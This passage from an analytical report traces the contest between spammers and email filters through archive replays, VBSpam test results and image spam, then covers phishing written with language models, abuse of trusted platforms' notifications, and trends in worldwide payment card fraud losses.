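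The two studies report similar results on extinction, but their agreement is weaker than it looks from the numbers. Pu and Webb didn't publish their sorting method, so Irwin and Friedman had to devise their own, which counts a trick as extinct even if it never appeared in the mail. Tricks that come and go in cycles would fall into the complex group, where neither study separates regular returns from random fluctuation.

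*A Study on Evolution of Email Spam Over Fifteen Years* (Wang, Irani and Pu, 2013) shows more clearly whether features of spam return after declining, because it tracks a few broad features of Guenter's archive up to 2013. The share of spam containing web-page formatting peaked in 2003, 2007 and 2009, with low points in 2006 and 2008. The share containing links peaked in 2004, 2008 and 2012. Both features come and go at irregular intervals, but honest senders also use formatting and links, so these changes need not reflect attempts to evade filters.

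Terry Sullivan reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *The Myth of Spam Volatility* (2004). As Guerra and colleagues describe it, he took the SpamAssassin results for 2,500 messages and used principal component analysis, a method that condenses many measurements into a few composite ones. A composite that stayed constant over time accounted for 70% of the information, and one that changed accounted for 16%. Sullivan concluded that spam evolves slowly, though the messages all came from one person's mail. In *Re* (2004), a post to a mailing list for filter developers, Juntunen says he had saved about 12,000 spams since late 2000 and run them all through one recent release.

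Sullivan's result is compatible with spammers and filter writers actively adapting to each other. A single set of rules can detect only the changes its writers already knew about. Also, a spammer whose message scores 5.5 needs to lower the score by only half a point to get through, so most of the message can stay the same.

### Half of all spam, nearly all of it detectable

Guerra and colleagues also used a clustering program to sort the messages into four groups by which releases caught them. The last row of the table gives each release's catch rate over the whole archive, averaged across the groups and weighted by their size.

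| Group | Share of archive | 2002 | 2003 | 2004 | 2005 | 2007 | 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undisguised spam | 41% | 57% | 79% | 83% | 88% | 98% | 97% |
| Caught reliably since 2007 | 36% | 7% | 6% | 2% | 22% | 100% | 99% |
| Caught only by the 2009 release | 12% | 18% | 20% | 1% | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Mostly missed by every release | 11% | 17% | 15% | 2% | 2% | 33% | 0% |
| All spam (calculated) | 100% | 30% | 39% | 35% | 44% | 80% | 87% |

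The newest releases have an advantage, because their developers could study most of the archive before writing the rules. Even so, the table supports Borenstein's claim that spam fighters must keep running to stay in place, at least for the rules, which needed constant work. A mail server still using the 2005 rules in 2010 would have missed about four in five messages of what had become the most common kind of spam.

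The second row shows that most common kind, which became dominant around 2004. The 2007 release was the first to catch it properly. It still made up almost half of all spam in 2010, which seems strange at first because the two newest releases caught about 99% of it.

But a trap records what spammers send, and they may well keep sending messages that most good filters stop. Sending costs so little that revenue from a few badly protected inboxes can cover the whole mailing, and not every mail server runs the latest filter release. So a trick can remain common long after the best filters have begun to stop it.

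The mixture may also reflect when the rules were written. SpamAssassin's developers seem to have written rules for a group only once it exceeded about 10% of spam, and to have let the rules lapse when it fell below that. The group that almost every release missed was common before 2002 and then nearly vanished. Guerra and colleagues think that an earlier release caught it well and that later developers no longer considered it worth the effort. By 2010 it was growing slightly again.

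### The image-spam episode

Image spam puts its text inside a picture so that the parser can't read it. It is the best-documented case of a single trick from its invention to its decline. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) dates it to 2005. Some engineers responded by using optical character recognition (OCR) to extract the text from suspicious pictures, then passing it to the ordinary filter. Others stored a digital fingerprint of each known spam picture and blocked exact copies.

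Spammers got around both fingerprinting and OCR by adding random noise to their images. Changing a few pixels gives a picture a new fingerprint, and speckles or distorted letters cause OCR errors. The noisy pictures looked much like CAPTCHAs, except that here the attacker was using them to defeat the defender's program. Researchers then trained classifiers that could distinguish spam images from photographs or charts by their visual features, without reading any text. An engineer at the filtering company MessageLabs told The Register (2007) that a number of large businesses had begun to block all email with image attachments.

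Image spam declined quickly. *The State of Spam* (2007), a monthly report from the security company Symantec, put it at nearly 52% of all spam at its peak in January 2007, 37% in March and 27% in April. Symantec's figure for May was 16%, and the share was down to 8% by July, according to SC Media's *Symantec says spam attachments up, image spam down*.

Spammers had meanwhile moved on to PDF files. In late June, Symantec saw one variant aimed at over 30 million people, with the same sort of picture as before inside a PDF. Estimates of how much spam used PDFs that summer ranged from 2.6% at the security company McAfee to about 30% at MessageLabs. eWeek's *Spam and the Housing Bust* reports that, by Symantec's count, PDF spam peaked at almost 20% and fell below 1% by the end of August. Google's *1 billion messages not served* (2007) reports that spammers that year also used spreadsheets, password-protected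 files and an audio recording promoting a stock.

During this time, spam's share of email hardly changed, at about 65% in June and 66% in July. This base rate shows that spammers didn't give up, but not how much of their mail reached anyone.

It is not clear that filters ended image spam. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2014), in *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments*, call the cause debatable, because pictures also took longer to produce and used more bandwidth, which limited how many messages a spammer could send. But time and bandwidth can't be the whole explanation if some spammers went on to put the same pictures into PDFs. Perhaps the filters made pictures take even longer to produce, by forcing spammers to generate a slightly different one for each batch.

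Image spam also came back, accounting for 13.5% of spam in one week of October 2008 and 13% in late April 2009, according to IBM. After almost five quiet years, another wave arrived in December 2013, technically cruder than the original. The spammers sent identical copies of a picture for six days on average, which a simple fingerprint would have stopped. IBM's analysts guessed that the senders expected filters to no longer check for image spam.

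This episode barely shows up in the archive that Guerra and colleagues used. Wang and colleagues found that image attachments never appeared in as many as 5% of its messages, even in months when Symantec and IBM were reporting 40% or more. *Is Email Business Dying?* (Wang, Irani and Pu, 2014), a longer version of the study, suggests that webmail services discouraged spammers from using images by hiding them by default. That might explain a low figure in general, but not why two collections of spam from the same winter differ so much. More likely, Guenter's bait addresses were on different spammers' lists. The replays cover only the spam that his traps attracted, and the spam reaching other inboxes may have changed differently over time.

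### Did the filters cause the changes?

Guerra and colleagues interpret the fall in matches after each release as a sign that spammers notice detection and adapt. This is plausible, but the same pattern would appear if spammers ignored SpamAssassin. Developers write rules for whatever spam is common at the time. If campaigns fade on their own, as the playing-card spam in Fawcett's study did, a rule written at the height of a campaign will match less and less spam afterwards. This would explain equally well why releases did best on spam from the year before they came out.

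One of their examples fits poorly with the idea that new filter rules made spammers drop their tricks. Pu and Webb had found that spammers took up tricks with hidden web-page code in 2003 and slowly gave them up from the end of that year, a decline they attributed to filters. Guerra and colleagues traced the relevant SpamAssassin rules to the June 2004 release and took this as confirming that explanation, but the decline had started about six months earlier. Other filters may have caught the trick sooner, in which case SpamAssassin's release dates are a poor guide to when filters began blocking it.

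The disappearance of some spam tricks is harder to explain by changes in fashion. One kind of badly faked message number fell from 23% of spam to 1%, and customers don't tire of such a fault as they might of a product. But the popular mailing program that produced it may have gone out of use. A stronger test would compare tricks that filter rules were written to catch with similar tricks that had no such rules.

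Guerra and colleagues also switched off every rule that consults an external blocklist, because past versions of the lists were not always available. Kantarcioglu and colleagues credited this kind of address-based filtering with part of the defenders' success, so the catch rates in the table are probably lower than real filters would have achieved, especially for older releases.

### Does a learned filter age in the same way?

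Most of the rules were hand-written, so the replays don't directly show how a machine-learning filter would age. Nachenahalli Bhuthegowda studied this more directly in a 2018 University of Oregon thesis, *Methods for Analyzing the Evolution of Email Spam*, by training a separate logistic regression model on each year of Guenter's spam from 2000 to 2016 and testing it on the other years. The features were words, pairs of words, and the hour and weekday of arrival.

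The model trained on data from 2000 lost accuracy rapidly after 2001 and then levelled off. Models trained on data from 2005, 2010 and 2015 stayed quite accurate across the whole period, and a model trained on all years together did better than any of them. This suggests that spam changed a great deal in the early 2000s and much less later, or that learned filters age better than hand-written rules. However, the training set for 2000 was very small, which alone could explain that model's loss of accuracy.

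The legitimate mail presents a more serious problem. Every model used the same set, from employees of the energy company Enron, dating from around 2000 and 2001. The names "dave" and "daren" were among the strongest signs of an honest message, while the strongest signs of spam included character encodings, such as one for Japanese, that the Enron mail may have lacked. A model can score well on this test by recognising Enron's mail and rejecting everything else, and its score will then hardly fall, however much spam changes.

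### Many spammers at different stages

Guerra and colleagues attribute the mix of old and new tricks to the number of spammers. Some senders take up new methods early, while others rely on old bulk-mail software or still believe in the old methods. They learn of a new filter at different times, if at all. Even if every spammer went through the same cycle of tricks, they would be at different points in it, so spam as a whole would look like a fairly steady mix. Models of the contest, by contrast, usually have one attacker, who drops a trick once it stops working.

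Suppose that between each SpamAssassin release and the next, a random 60% of spammers adopt the latest tricks and the rest carry on as before. If all send equal amounts, 60% of spam will belong to the newest generation, 24% to the one before and 16% to older ones. In 2010, the shares were about 60%, a little over 15% and up to 25%. Unequal skill could explain the extra very old spam, if some senders hardly ever update, but so could imprecise matching between messages and releases.

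This makes it risky for a defender to discard old rules. The 2009 release caught almost none of the early spam in the table's fourth group, while the 2007 release caught a third of it. Running both and blocking whatever either flags would raise the calculated catch rate over the archive from 87% to about 91%. Guerra and colleagues recommend trying such combinations, since a filter that follows only the newest spam may let old spam back in. In the Oregon thesis's simulated attacks, the best filter also used older spam, retraining on the altered messages from every round, though this gave it more data to learn from than filters that kept only the latest batch.

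Keeping old rules may increase false positives. A filter that blocks whatever either release flags also blocks any legitimate mail that either one flags by mistake. Guerra and colleagues ran the releases only on spam, so their experiment doesn't show how much legitimate mail would be blocked to gain the extra four points.

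## Independent filter tests and counts of email traffic

Spam's share of email peaked in 2009 at about 85%, but in tests that winter most commercial filters still caught over 98% of it. These figures contradicted two earlier predictions. In January 2004, Bill Gates predicted that spam would be solved within two years, and an early blogger predicted that Bayesian filters would be largely useless three months after a big email provider adopted them. Gates's forecast looks better if "solved" means keeping spam out of inboxes. Grooten (2019) called spam a problem that "has almost been solved", but qualified this in his title, *The spam that is hardest to block is often the most damaging*.

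### The same mail for every filter

Virus Bulletin has run VBSpam, a comparative test of spam filters, several times a year since 2009. Its staff combine live spam, mostly from spam traps run by outside organisations, with legitimate messages and newsletters. Every product receives each message at the same moment, along with the original sender's internet address, so it can consult blocklists as it would in normal use. Unlike the archive replays, the test uses spam being sent that week. *VBSpam email security comparative review* (Răileanu and Luca, 2026) covers the June 2026 round, which ran for 16 days in May with 97,781 spams, 1,177 legitimate messages and 53 newsletters.

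A filter could reach a high catch rate by blocking nearly everything. Virus Bulletin therefore subtracts five times the false positive rate from the catch rate and certifies only products that score at least 98. In the *VBSpam email security comparative review* (Răileanu and Luca, 2025), a filter from the company Coro caught 99.758% of spam but blocked 4 of 1,061 legitimate messages, which lowered its score to 97.884.

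Bitdefender's filter and Fortinet's FortiMail took part at both ends of the series. *VBSpam comparative review* (Grooten, 2010) reported that Bitdefender caught 98.14% of spam and wrongly blocked 0.605% of legitimate mail, while FortiMail caught 98.40% and blocked 0.427%. In June 2026, Bitdefender caught 99.982% of spam and FortiMail caught 99.950%, and neither blocked any legitimate mail.

Most of the gain in catch rates came early. In Grooten's *VBSpam comparative review January 2014*, every full product caught at least 99.4% of spam, and by Grooten and Răileanu's *VBSpam comparative review March 2016* the average was 99.93%. The table also includes Răileanu and Luca's *VBSpam Email Security Comparative Review* (2021) and their *VBSpam email security comparative review* of March 2026. It gives leak rates because large differences are hard to see in catch rates this close to 100%.

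| Review | Spam missed per 10,000, Bitdefender | Spam missed per 10,000, FortiMail | Legitimate mail blocked, Bitdefender | Legitimate mail blocked, FortiMail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2010 | 186 | 160 | 0.605% | 0.427% |
| January 2014 | 10 | 12 | 0 | 0.05% |
| March 2016 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 0 | 0 |
| September 2021 | 5.9 | 20.4 | 0 | 0 |
| December 2025 | 0.8 | 8.0 | 0 | 0 |
| March 2026 | 2.1 | 10.8 | 0 | 0 |
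| June 2026 | 1.8 | 5.0 | 0 | 0 |

Since 2014, both products have caught between 99.8% and 100% of the spam in these rounds, but FortiMail missed 17 times as much spam in 2021 as in 2016. A user might not notice the difference, but a spammer would, because income from spam depends almost entirely on the few messages that get through.

### What the traps leave out

Part of the early improvement comes from a change in the test. In the 2010 round, 22,347 of the spam messages had been sent to Virus Bulletin's own working addresses, and all 14 full products did worse on these than on spam from traps. On average, they missed 6.4% of the spam sent to real addresses and 0.8% of the trap spam. Later rounds used only outside feeds. The improvement is still large on spam from Project Honey Pot, a network of traps that supplied mail throughout the tests. Bitdefender went from missing 1.14% of this spam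 to missing 0.009%, and FortiMail went from 1.21% to 0.055%.

That eightfold gap gives reason to distrust the absolute level of any VBSpam score. Grooten warned in 2010 that a 98% catch rate in the test did not mean a product would catch 98% of a customer's spam. Spam traps attract bulk mail but very little of the mail that a criminal writes for one accountant, because no accountant reads mail at a trap address.

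The sample of legitimate email is also small, at 1,177 messages. A filter that wrongly blocks one legitimate message in 400 would still have about a 5% chance of blocking none of them. Half of the products tested in June 2026 took the test privately, so their results remain unpublished. Companies with poor filters have more reason to choose private testing, so the published scores probably make the industry's filters look better than they are.

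### The setbacks of 2012, 2013 and 2015

If the contest oscillated, catch rates should fall in some rounds and recover later. The clearest case is from 2012. *Latest VBSpam test results show drop in spam catch rates again* (Grooten, 2012) reported that the average filter missed one spam in 700 in March and one in 167 in July, a fourfold rise from 0.14% to 0.60%. In November, Virus Bulletin (2012) reported that many catch rates had improved again.

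Grooten attributed this to spammers getting better at delivery. Botnet takedowns and new rules at internet providers had cut the volume they could send, so they had to earn more from each message. Ullrich (2012) was less worried, writing in *Virus Bulletin Spam Filter Test*, a note for the SANS Internet Storm Center, that the takedowns had removed a lot of easily recognised spam and that what remained was more varied and harder to classify. Grooten agreed in a mailing-list post, *spam down?*, that the vanished spam had been relatively easy to block.

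An invented example shows how this could happen without any spammer improving. Suppose that of a million spam messages, 990,000 are easy to catch and 10,000 are hard. The filter misses one in 2,000 of the easy messages and one in ten of the hard ones, so it lets in 1,495, or 0.15%. If a takedown then removes four-fifths of the easy spam, the filter lets in 1,099 of the remaining 208,000 messages. Its leak rate rises to 0.53%, although about a quarter less spam reaches users.

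But for this to explain the whole fourfold rise, total spam would have had to fall to a quarter of its earlier volume. According to the security company Kaspersky, spam's share of email fell from 80.3% in 2011 to 72.1% in 2012. That drop, from about 4.1 spam messages per legitimate message to 2.6, is much too small. Unless the spam reaching Virus Bulletin's traps fell far more steeply than spam elsewhere, spammers had improved.

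The spammers seem to have done this by changing where they sent from. Virus Bulletin (2012), in *Spam catch rates drop in latest VBSpam test*, found that catch rates fell most at the perimeter, where a filter checks the sender before reading the message, and suspected that spammers were using legitimate services. Catch rates fell again in early 2013, when 15 of 19 products missed more spam than in the previous round. Grooten (2013), in *Catch rates drop in latest VBSpam tests*, pointed to a report that much spam now came from hijacked web hosts instead of home computers. A blocklist can bar a home computer from sending mail directly with little risk, but a web host may also be sending its owner's legitimate mail. Grooten (2013), in *Latest VBSpam tests show web host spam harder to block*, found that most products had improved by June but had not returned to their earlier levels.

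The results varied much more for Spamhaus, an organisation that publishes blocklists. Its combined lists of addresses and domains caught 97.1% of the spam in the January 2010 review, 91.0% in January 2014 and 97.8% in March 2016. Blocking by sender reputation thus became less effective against spammers and then recovered. Complete filters showed hardly any such drop in the same three reviews, presumably because their other checks caught what the lists missed.

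The swing in 2015 was shorter. *Latest spam filter test sees significant drop in catch rates* (Grooten, 2015) reported an average leak rate of 0.18% in February and 0.4% in the spring. *Catch rates bounce back in latest spam filter test* (Grooten, 2015) reported that the rate had fallen to 0.13% by the next round. Grooten cautioned against reading much into either change.

These oscillations are real but small. Someone who is sent 100 spams a day would have seen about one a week in March 2012 and four a week that July. Spammers' deliveries quadrupled, but the user was only slightly more annoyed. So the contest's outcomes had stabilized for users well before they did for spammers.

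Individual products can do much worse. Coro's filter missed 0.24% of spam in the December 2025 review, 7.2% in March 2026 and 0.08% in June. The best filters caught more than 99.9% throughout, so the cause was probably the product rather than the spam. The filter may have been set too cautiously after its false positives in December, but by June it had a high catch rate and no false positives.

### Gaps that last a few hours

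A 16-day average also hides what happens at the start of a campaign. In August 2021, a one-day campaign carrying the banking malware Dridex got past most of the tested filters for its first four hours. On 3 November 2025, a phishing campaign (one that tricks people into giving away passwords or payment details) aimed at Office 365 users got past most filters between 15:12 and 17:33. Opening the attachment loaded a live phishing page.

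Field measurements show a delay between the start of a new spam campaign and the filter's response to it. In 2015, Grooten described spam filtering as almost entirely reactive and worried that small campaigns might go unnoticed. If a filter needs two hours to react, a campaign that ends within two hours faces only the old filter. In February 2026, Răileanu and Luca saw a campaign that lasted about five minutes, in which someone had inserted dating lures into a real newsletter from a French tourism institute. Such short campaigns reach few people, though, and the attacker needs a new one each time, so speed limits the volume of spam even when every message gets through.

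### The open-source filter that fell behind

Rspamd, a free open-source filter, has done far worse than its commercial rivals in recent tests.

| Review | Rspamd's catch rate | Rspamd's false positive rate | Premium version's catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2021 | 97.1% | 0.93% | not tested |
| December 2025 | 79.2% | 0.28% | 98.8% |
| March 2026 | 75.2% | 0.47% | 98.5% |
| June 2026 | 68.0% | 3.31% | 93.0% |

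Between 2021 and June 2026, Rspamd's catch rate fell from 94% to 71% on Project Honey Pot's spam and from 98% to 63% on Abusix's, so the change in the mix of feeds between these rounds doesn't explain the decline. Bitdefender and FortiMail improved over the same period. Spam had evidently become harder for a basic filter to catch, which fits Borenstein's view that defenders must keep improving just to maintain their results.

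The commercial products have fresh data about current attacks, which the basic version of Rspamd may lack. A company that filters mail for thousands of customers can see a campaign at one of them and block it at all the others. Results in the 2021 review suggest that such data helps. Spamhaus entered a filter that connected SpamAssassin, the free program from the archive replays, to Spamhaus's own live data service. It caught 99.63% of spam and blocked no legitimate messages, while Rspamd caught 97.08% and blocked 27 legitimate messages.

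A free filter can still catch nearly all spam. Scrollout, another open-source filter, caught 99.97% in March 2016, though with more false positives than any other product in that round. The comparison with Spamhaus's entry doesn't isolate the effect of shared data, because the two filters also differ in their rules. A proper test would run the same program with and without the live feed. Until someone does that, shared data is a plausible explanation for much of the gap. If it is correct, the defenders' advantage depends partly on how many mailboxes they can watch, and a newcomer could not match that with a better algorithm alone.

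### What gets past Microsoft

In June 2026, Virus Bulletin's *VB ESA* (2026) reported a first test of filters that companies add to Microsoft 365. Neither Microsoft's nor Google's mail service was among the products tested publicly that month, but to measure what an add-on contributes, the testers had to record what Microsoft's basic filter let through.

| Type of message | Sent | Wrongly handled by Microsoft's basic filter |
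|---|---|---|
| Spam | 25,610 | 108 let through (0.4%) |
| Phishing | 3,704 | 0 let through |
| Malware | 234 | 6 let through (2.6%) |
| Legitimate | 376 | 5 blocked (1.3%) |

Virus Bulletin warns against generalising about Microsoft 365 from one configuration and one sample. The counting rule also slightly favours Microsoft, because it treats a message as stopped if the service quarantined it in any of several parallel runs.

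The results for the 108 spams may be more useful. One add-on caught 107 of them and the other caught 99, so the messages were detectable, and a spammer who finds a gap in one company's filter has not necessarily found one in another's. All the products processed the same mail, but each used its own data and rules.

Microsoft makes stronger claims for Defender, its fuller security product, which Virus Bulletin left switched off. Microsoft (2026) reports that Defender missed fewer high-severity threats between February and April 2026 than any rival gateway it evaluated. Microsoft also found that add-on filters helped much more with promotional and bulk mail than with malicious messages or spam. This is weaker evidence than an outside test because Microsoft was evaluating its own product.

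### Less spam, but not less harm

Kaspersky's counts give the base rate over a similar period. According to Kaspersky's *Spam in 2011* (2012), spam peaked at 85.2% of email in 2009. The share was 82.2% in 2010 and 72.1% in 2012. By 2025 it was down to 44.99%, as Kaspersky's *Spam and phishing in 2025* reports in its statistics. (Some copies misprint this as 99% in the opening summary.)

The amount of spam fell along with its share of email, at least at first. Virus Bulletin's *Different focus on spam needed* (2013) says that everyone agreed global volume was well below its peak of late 2008, although accurate figures were hard to get. Kaspersky's *Spam in 2012* (2013) attributes the decline mainly to the spread of filters to almost every email system. If that is right, filters blocked spam and also led spammers to send less of it, because it was less worth sending.

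Multiplying the ratio of spam to legitimate email by a filter's leak rate gives a rough estimate of how much spam reaches a user. There were 5.8 spams for every legitimate message at the 2009 peak and 0.8 in 2025. With FortiMail's leak rates from January 2010 and June 2026, a user would have received about 900 spams per 10,000 legitimate messages at the start and 4 at the end. The change in traffic accounts for a factor of 7 and the better filter for a factor of 32. The estimate combines Kaspersky's traffic data with leak rates measured on spam from Virus Bulletin's traps, so only the orders of magnitude mean much.

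Spam's share of email and the amount that gets past filters can also change independently. Kaspersky's busiest month of 2025 was November, when spam reached 52.87% of email. In the test Virus Bulletin was running in the first half of that month, Bitdefender had its lowest leak rate in the table. In 2012, the share of spam fell while more of it got through. Virus Bulletin argued in 2013 that what happens before the filter "doesn't matter too much" to users, who see only the email it lets through.

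Even the number of delivered messages is a poor measure of harm. In the 2021 test, only one of the 144,192 spam emails was part of an infection chain leading to Zeppelin, ransomware that encrypts the victim's files. Half of the tested filters missed it. Missing it raised a product's leak rate by less than a thousandth of a percentage point, but on a real network that email could have done more harm than all the other missed messages together.

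The mix of mail may also be getting more dangerous. Kaspersky (2026) reports that its products blocked 15% more malicious and potentially unwanted attachments in 2025 than in 2024, while spam's share of email fell by 2.28 percentage points. Some of that rise could come from changes in Kaspersky's customer base.

### Phishing written by language models

Language models can write fluent, varied messages in almost any language, so one might have expected them to defeat filters that look for telltale wording. Attackers appear to use them widely. *SoK* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on the subject, cites an industry report in which 82.6% of phishing emails showed signs of AI use. That is a loose standard, and the figure doesn't show how many messages a model wrote entirely.

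Four commercial products appear in both the September 2021 VBSpam review, which predates ChatGPT, and the June 2026 review. All four caught a larger share of phishing emails in the later review.

| Product | Phishing missed, September 2021 | Phishing missed, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Bitdefender | 0.57% | 0.06% |
| FortiMail | 1.70% | 0.05% |
| N-able Mail Assure | 0.50% | 0.05% |
| NoSpamProxy | 0.78% | 0.01% |

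Their average leak rate for phishing fell from 0.89% to 0.04%, while that of the open-source Rspamd rose from 19% to 45%. Rspamd also got worse at catching spam in general. In early 2013, most products missed at least 10% of the phishing samples, though these came from a different supplier.

The commercial products probably succeed partly because filters can stop most bulk mail without judging its prose. Spamhaus's lists caught 97.8% of spam in March 2016 using only the sending address and the domains in the message. Attackers can use a language model to reword the text, but they still need addresses to send from and domains to link to. Learned text classifiers therefore deserve only limited credit for the overall catch rate, and they may matter most for the last two or three percent.

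The tests are much less informative about targeted phishing, where language models may help attackers most. Roman Dedenok, an anti-spam expert at Kaspersky, says that generative AI lets attackers adapt tone, language and context to each target with little effort. Chen and colleagues cite another industry figure, that AI-enabled campaigns got up to 54% of recipients to click, compared with about 12% for traditional ones. If a typical campaign had improved that much, each delivered message would do more than four times the damage, and a filter would have to cut the share of messages it lets through by the same factor to keep total harm from rising. But 54% is the best case, and the two groups of campaigns may have differed in ways other than the use of AI.

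### Borrowing a trusted sender

Attackers have a more direct answer to sender reputation, which is to have a respectable company send the message for them. The OpenAI version described by Kaspersky works in three steps:

1. The scammer opens an account and creates an organisation, putting a fraudulent link or telephone number in the field for its name.
2. The scammer adds the victims' email addresses as members.
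3. OpenAI's system automatically sends each victim an invitation that includes the organisation's name.

The invitation really does come from OpenAI, so the sender checks that are now standard in email can only confirm this. SPF lets the owner of a domain list the servers allowed to send its mail, DKIM adds a digital signature, and DMARC lets the owner specify what recipients should do when both checks fail. Google, Yahoo, PayPal and Facebook were among DMARC's early backers, and Kaspersky attributed part of the decline in spam in 2012 to providers that required DKIM signatures. All three make it harder for outsiders to impersonate a company, but they don't help when a stranger can type text into the company's own notifications.

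Răileanu and Luca found the same method in each of the three latest reviews in the table. Scammers used Freshservice, a help-desk service, to pose as a Belgian insurer and the Finnish tax authority, and Jira, a tool for tracking tasks and customer requests, to pose as a Danish domain registry. In another case, a purchase order came from a Microsoft 365 account that had probably been hijacked, and it passed every sender check. Kaspersky reports similar abuse of Google Forms, Google Groups and YouTube notifications.

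A filter can't simply block Jira, because thousands of companies depend on its notifications. A false positive would do more harm, so the filter has to rely more on the email's content. Attackers respond by moving the harmful content out of the email's text. The purchase order's text was short and harmless, but an attached Word document contained the dangerous link. Other messages carry a PDF with a QR code that opens a phishing page on the victim's phone, away from the protections of an office computer. Some give only a WhatsApp number, and the fraud begins in a later conversation that no email filter can read.

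Little of this is wholly new. The hardest spam to block in the January 2014 test was an Italian debt advertisement with links to Google Drive. Like image spam, phishing through calendar invitations came back after several years of little use. Kaspersky saw a lot of it in 2019 and again in 2025, when attackers used it against companies.

In June 2026, Răileanu and Luca named the use of trusted services and of payloads kept outside the email as the notable threats in that test round, yet eight of the eleven public products caught at least 99.89% of spam with no false positives. Either the leading filters can now handle these methods, or such messages are still too rare in the spam traps to affect the average. Spam traps are a poor way to measure scams aimed at one company's finance department, and losses from payment fraud may be a better measure.

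## Payment fraud losses over the long run

Fraud took 6.43 cents of every $100 that passed through payment cards in 2024, down from 6.97 cents in 2015. The 2024 figure comes from the Nilson Report's *Global Card Fraud Losses at $33 Billion* (2026). By this measure, the balance between card criminals and banks has barely changed in a decade, though card fraud losses in dollars rose by half. The card figures also exclude fraud in which victims send the money themselves, which now costs almost as much as card fraud in Britain.

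### From payment to score to label

When someone buys a coat online, at least two models may score the payment while the customer waits. The shop's payment processor checks the device, the delivery address and the card's recent use at other shops. The card network then passes the request to the bank that issued the card, which compares the payment with the account's history. The bank approves the payment, declines it or asks the customer for more proof of identity.

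Banks began using neural networks to detect payment fraud in the early 1990s. A neural network passes its inputs through layers of weighted sums, which lets it respond to combinations of inputs. For example, a foreign shop, an expensive phone and a tiny payment one minute earlier may each be ordinary, but together they suggest that a thief has tested a stolen card and is now spending on it. Engineers had to summarise the account's history for these networks in features such as the number of payments in the past hour. The large payment models of 2025 and 2026 learn more of these features directly from long sequences of payments, much as language models learn from text. Banks still need payments labelled as fraudulent or honest to tell the two apart.

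Nguyen and colleagues found that fraud labels for card payments arrive within days or weeks, but labels for scams can take far longer. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), from the British banks' trade association, says victims of investment and romance scams sometimes take years to realise they have been scammed. The average romance scam involves 9.7 payments, all of which are labelled as honest in the bank's training data until the victim reports the scam.

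Suppose, for example, that 10,000 payments share a suspicious pattern, and 1,000 of them are scams. If victims have reported only 400 so far, a model trained on those labels will put the risk at 4%, when it is 10%. A bank that intervenes at 5% will then let the whole group through. Retraining every night won't fix this, because victims haven't yet reported the other 600 scams.

Some of the labels that do arrive are wrong, because some customers dispute purchases that they made themselves.

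### Worldwide card losses since 2009

The Nilson Report, a trade newsletter that surveys more than 2,000 financial companies, publishes the longest worldwide series on card fraud losses. It divides the fraud losses of card issuers, merchants and payment processors by the total value of card purchases and cash withdrawals. A loss rate of one cent per $100 is one basis point.

| Year | Losses, $ billion | Cents lost per $100 |
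|---|---|---|
| 2009 | not given | 4.71 |
| 2010 | 7.60 | 4.46 |
| 2012 | 11.27 | 5.22 |
| 2014, as first published | 16.31 | 5.65 |
| 2014, as revised | 18.1 (calculated) | 6.21 |
| 2015 | 21.84 | 6.97 |
| 2016 | 22.80 | 7.15 (calculated) |
| 2017 | 24.26 | 7.11 (calculated) |
| 2018 | 27.85 | 6.86 |
| 2019 | 28.65 | 6.78 |
| 2020 | 28.58 | 6.81 |
| 2021 | 32.34 | 6.61 (calculated) |
| 2022 | 33.45 | 6.81 |
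| 2023 | 33.83 | 6.58 |
| 2024 | 33.41 | 6.43 |

The card fraud loss rate fell for about a decade before 2010, according to PYMNTS's *U.S. Leads the World in Credit Card Fraud, states The Nilson Report*. It then rose by about 60% in six years and has since gradually fallen by a tenth. The Paypers' *Global card fraud losses reach USD 11.27 bln in 2012* provides a figure from the period of increase. Even at the end of that period, the rate was below its 1970s peak, according to the Nilson Report's *Card Fraud Losses Reach $21.84 Billion in 2015*.

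Part of the rise is due to bookkeeping, since the newsletter revised its 2014 rate upwards by a tenth within a year. The newsletter had also probably begun to count more payments by 2018, so that year's fall in the rate may not be real. Losses and volume in the Nilson Report's *Card Fraud Losses Reach $24.26 Billion* give a rate of 7.11 cents for 2017, and the Nilson Report's *Card Fraud Losses Reach $27.85 Billion* (2019) gives 6.86 cents for 2018. These figures imply that card volume grew by 19% in 2018, after growing by 7% in 2017. The earlier rise was at least partly real, since the Federal Reserve's *Changes in U.S. Payments Fraud from 2012 to 2016* also found that American card fraud rates went up.

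Since 2015, the rate has stayed between 6.4 and 7.2 cents, a range narrow enough to call settled. The Nilson Report's *Card Fraud Losses Dip to $28.58 Billion* already called the rate steady, and the 2021 figures in the Nilson Report's *Card Fraud Losses Worldwide* fall in the same range. Before 2015, the rate made one slow swing that lasted years. That doesn't look like the quick back-and-forth between two learning programs in the game theory, though annual averages would hide any swings that lasted only a few weeks.

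The Nilson Report had no 2025 figure when it published *Darwinium Fights Cyber Fraud from Generative AI*, but it expected another fall. It also projects losses of $48.5 billion in 2034, or 5.7 cents per $100. It has underestimated the rate before. ATM Marketplace's *US generates 21 pct. of card volume, 48 pct. of card fraud* (2015) gives its forecast for 2020 as 5.26 cents, but the actual rate was 6.81.

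### Chips and the move online

A magnetic stripe gives the same data at every payment, so a criminal who copies it has a working card. A chip uses a secret key to compute a new code each time, so a copied code won't work for the next payment. British losses to counterfeit cards have been falling since 2008, to £36.9 million in 2016 and £4.7 million in 2025, and UK Finance credits chips for the decline. Criminals use most of the remaining fakes in countries that accept the stripe.

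Chips also lowered the total for a time. The European Central Bank found that card fraud in the euro payments area peaked at 0.050% of card spending in 2009 and fell to 0.040% in 2010. It attributed the fall to technology, mainly chips. Fox Business' *U.S. banks losing ground on card security* reports that European and Asian banks were improving card security while American banks and shops balked at the cost of converting to chips.

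By 2014, the United States was losing 12.75 cents per $100 to fraud, and the rest of the world 3.73 cents. David Robertson, the Nilson Report's publisher, said that no factor mattered more than the lack of chips in American cards. There is no reason to think that American banks had worse scoring models.

American banks and shops have since switched to chips. In 2014, counterfeiting made up $3.89 billion of the country's $7.86 billion in losses. If chips had ended counterfeiting and no other fraud had grown, the American rate would have fallen to about 6.4 cents per $100. But the Nilson Report's *Card Fraud Losses Worldwide in 2023* (2024) puts American losses at $14.32 billion on $13.007 trillion, or 11.0 cents per $100, so the rate fell by just over a quarter of that amount. Figures for 2024 imply 10.2 cents for the United States and 5.1 cents elsewhere.

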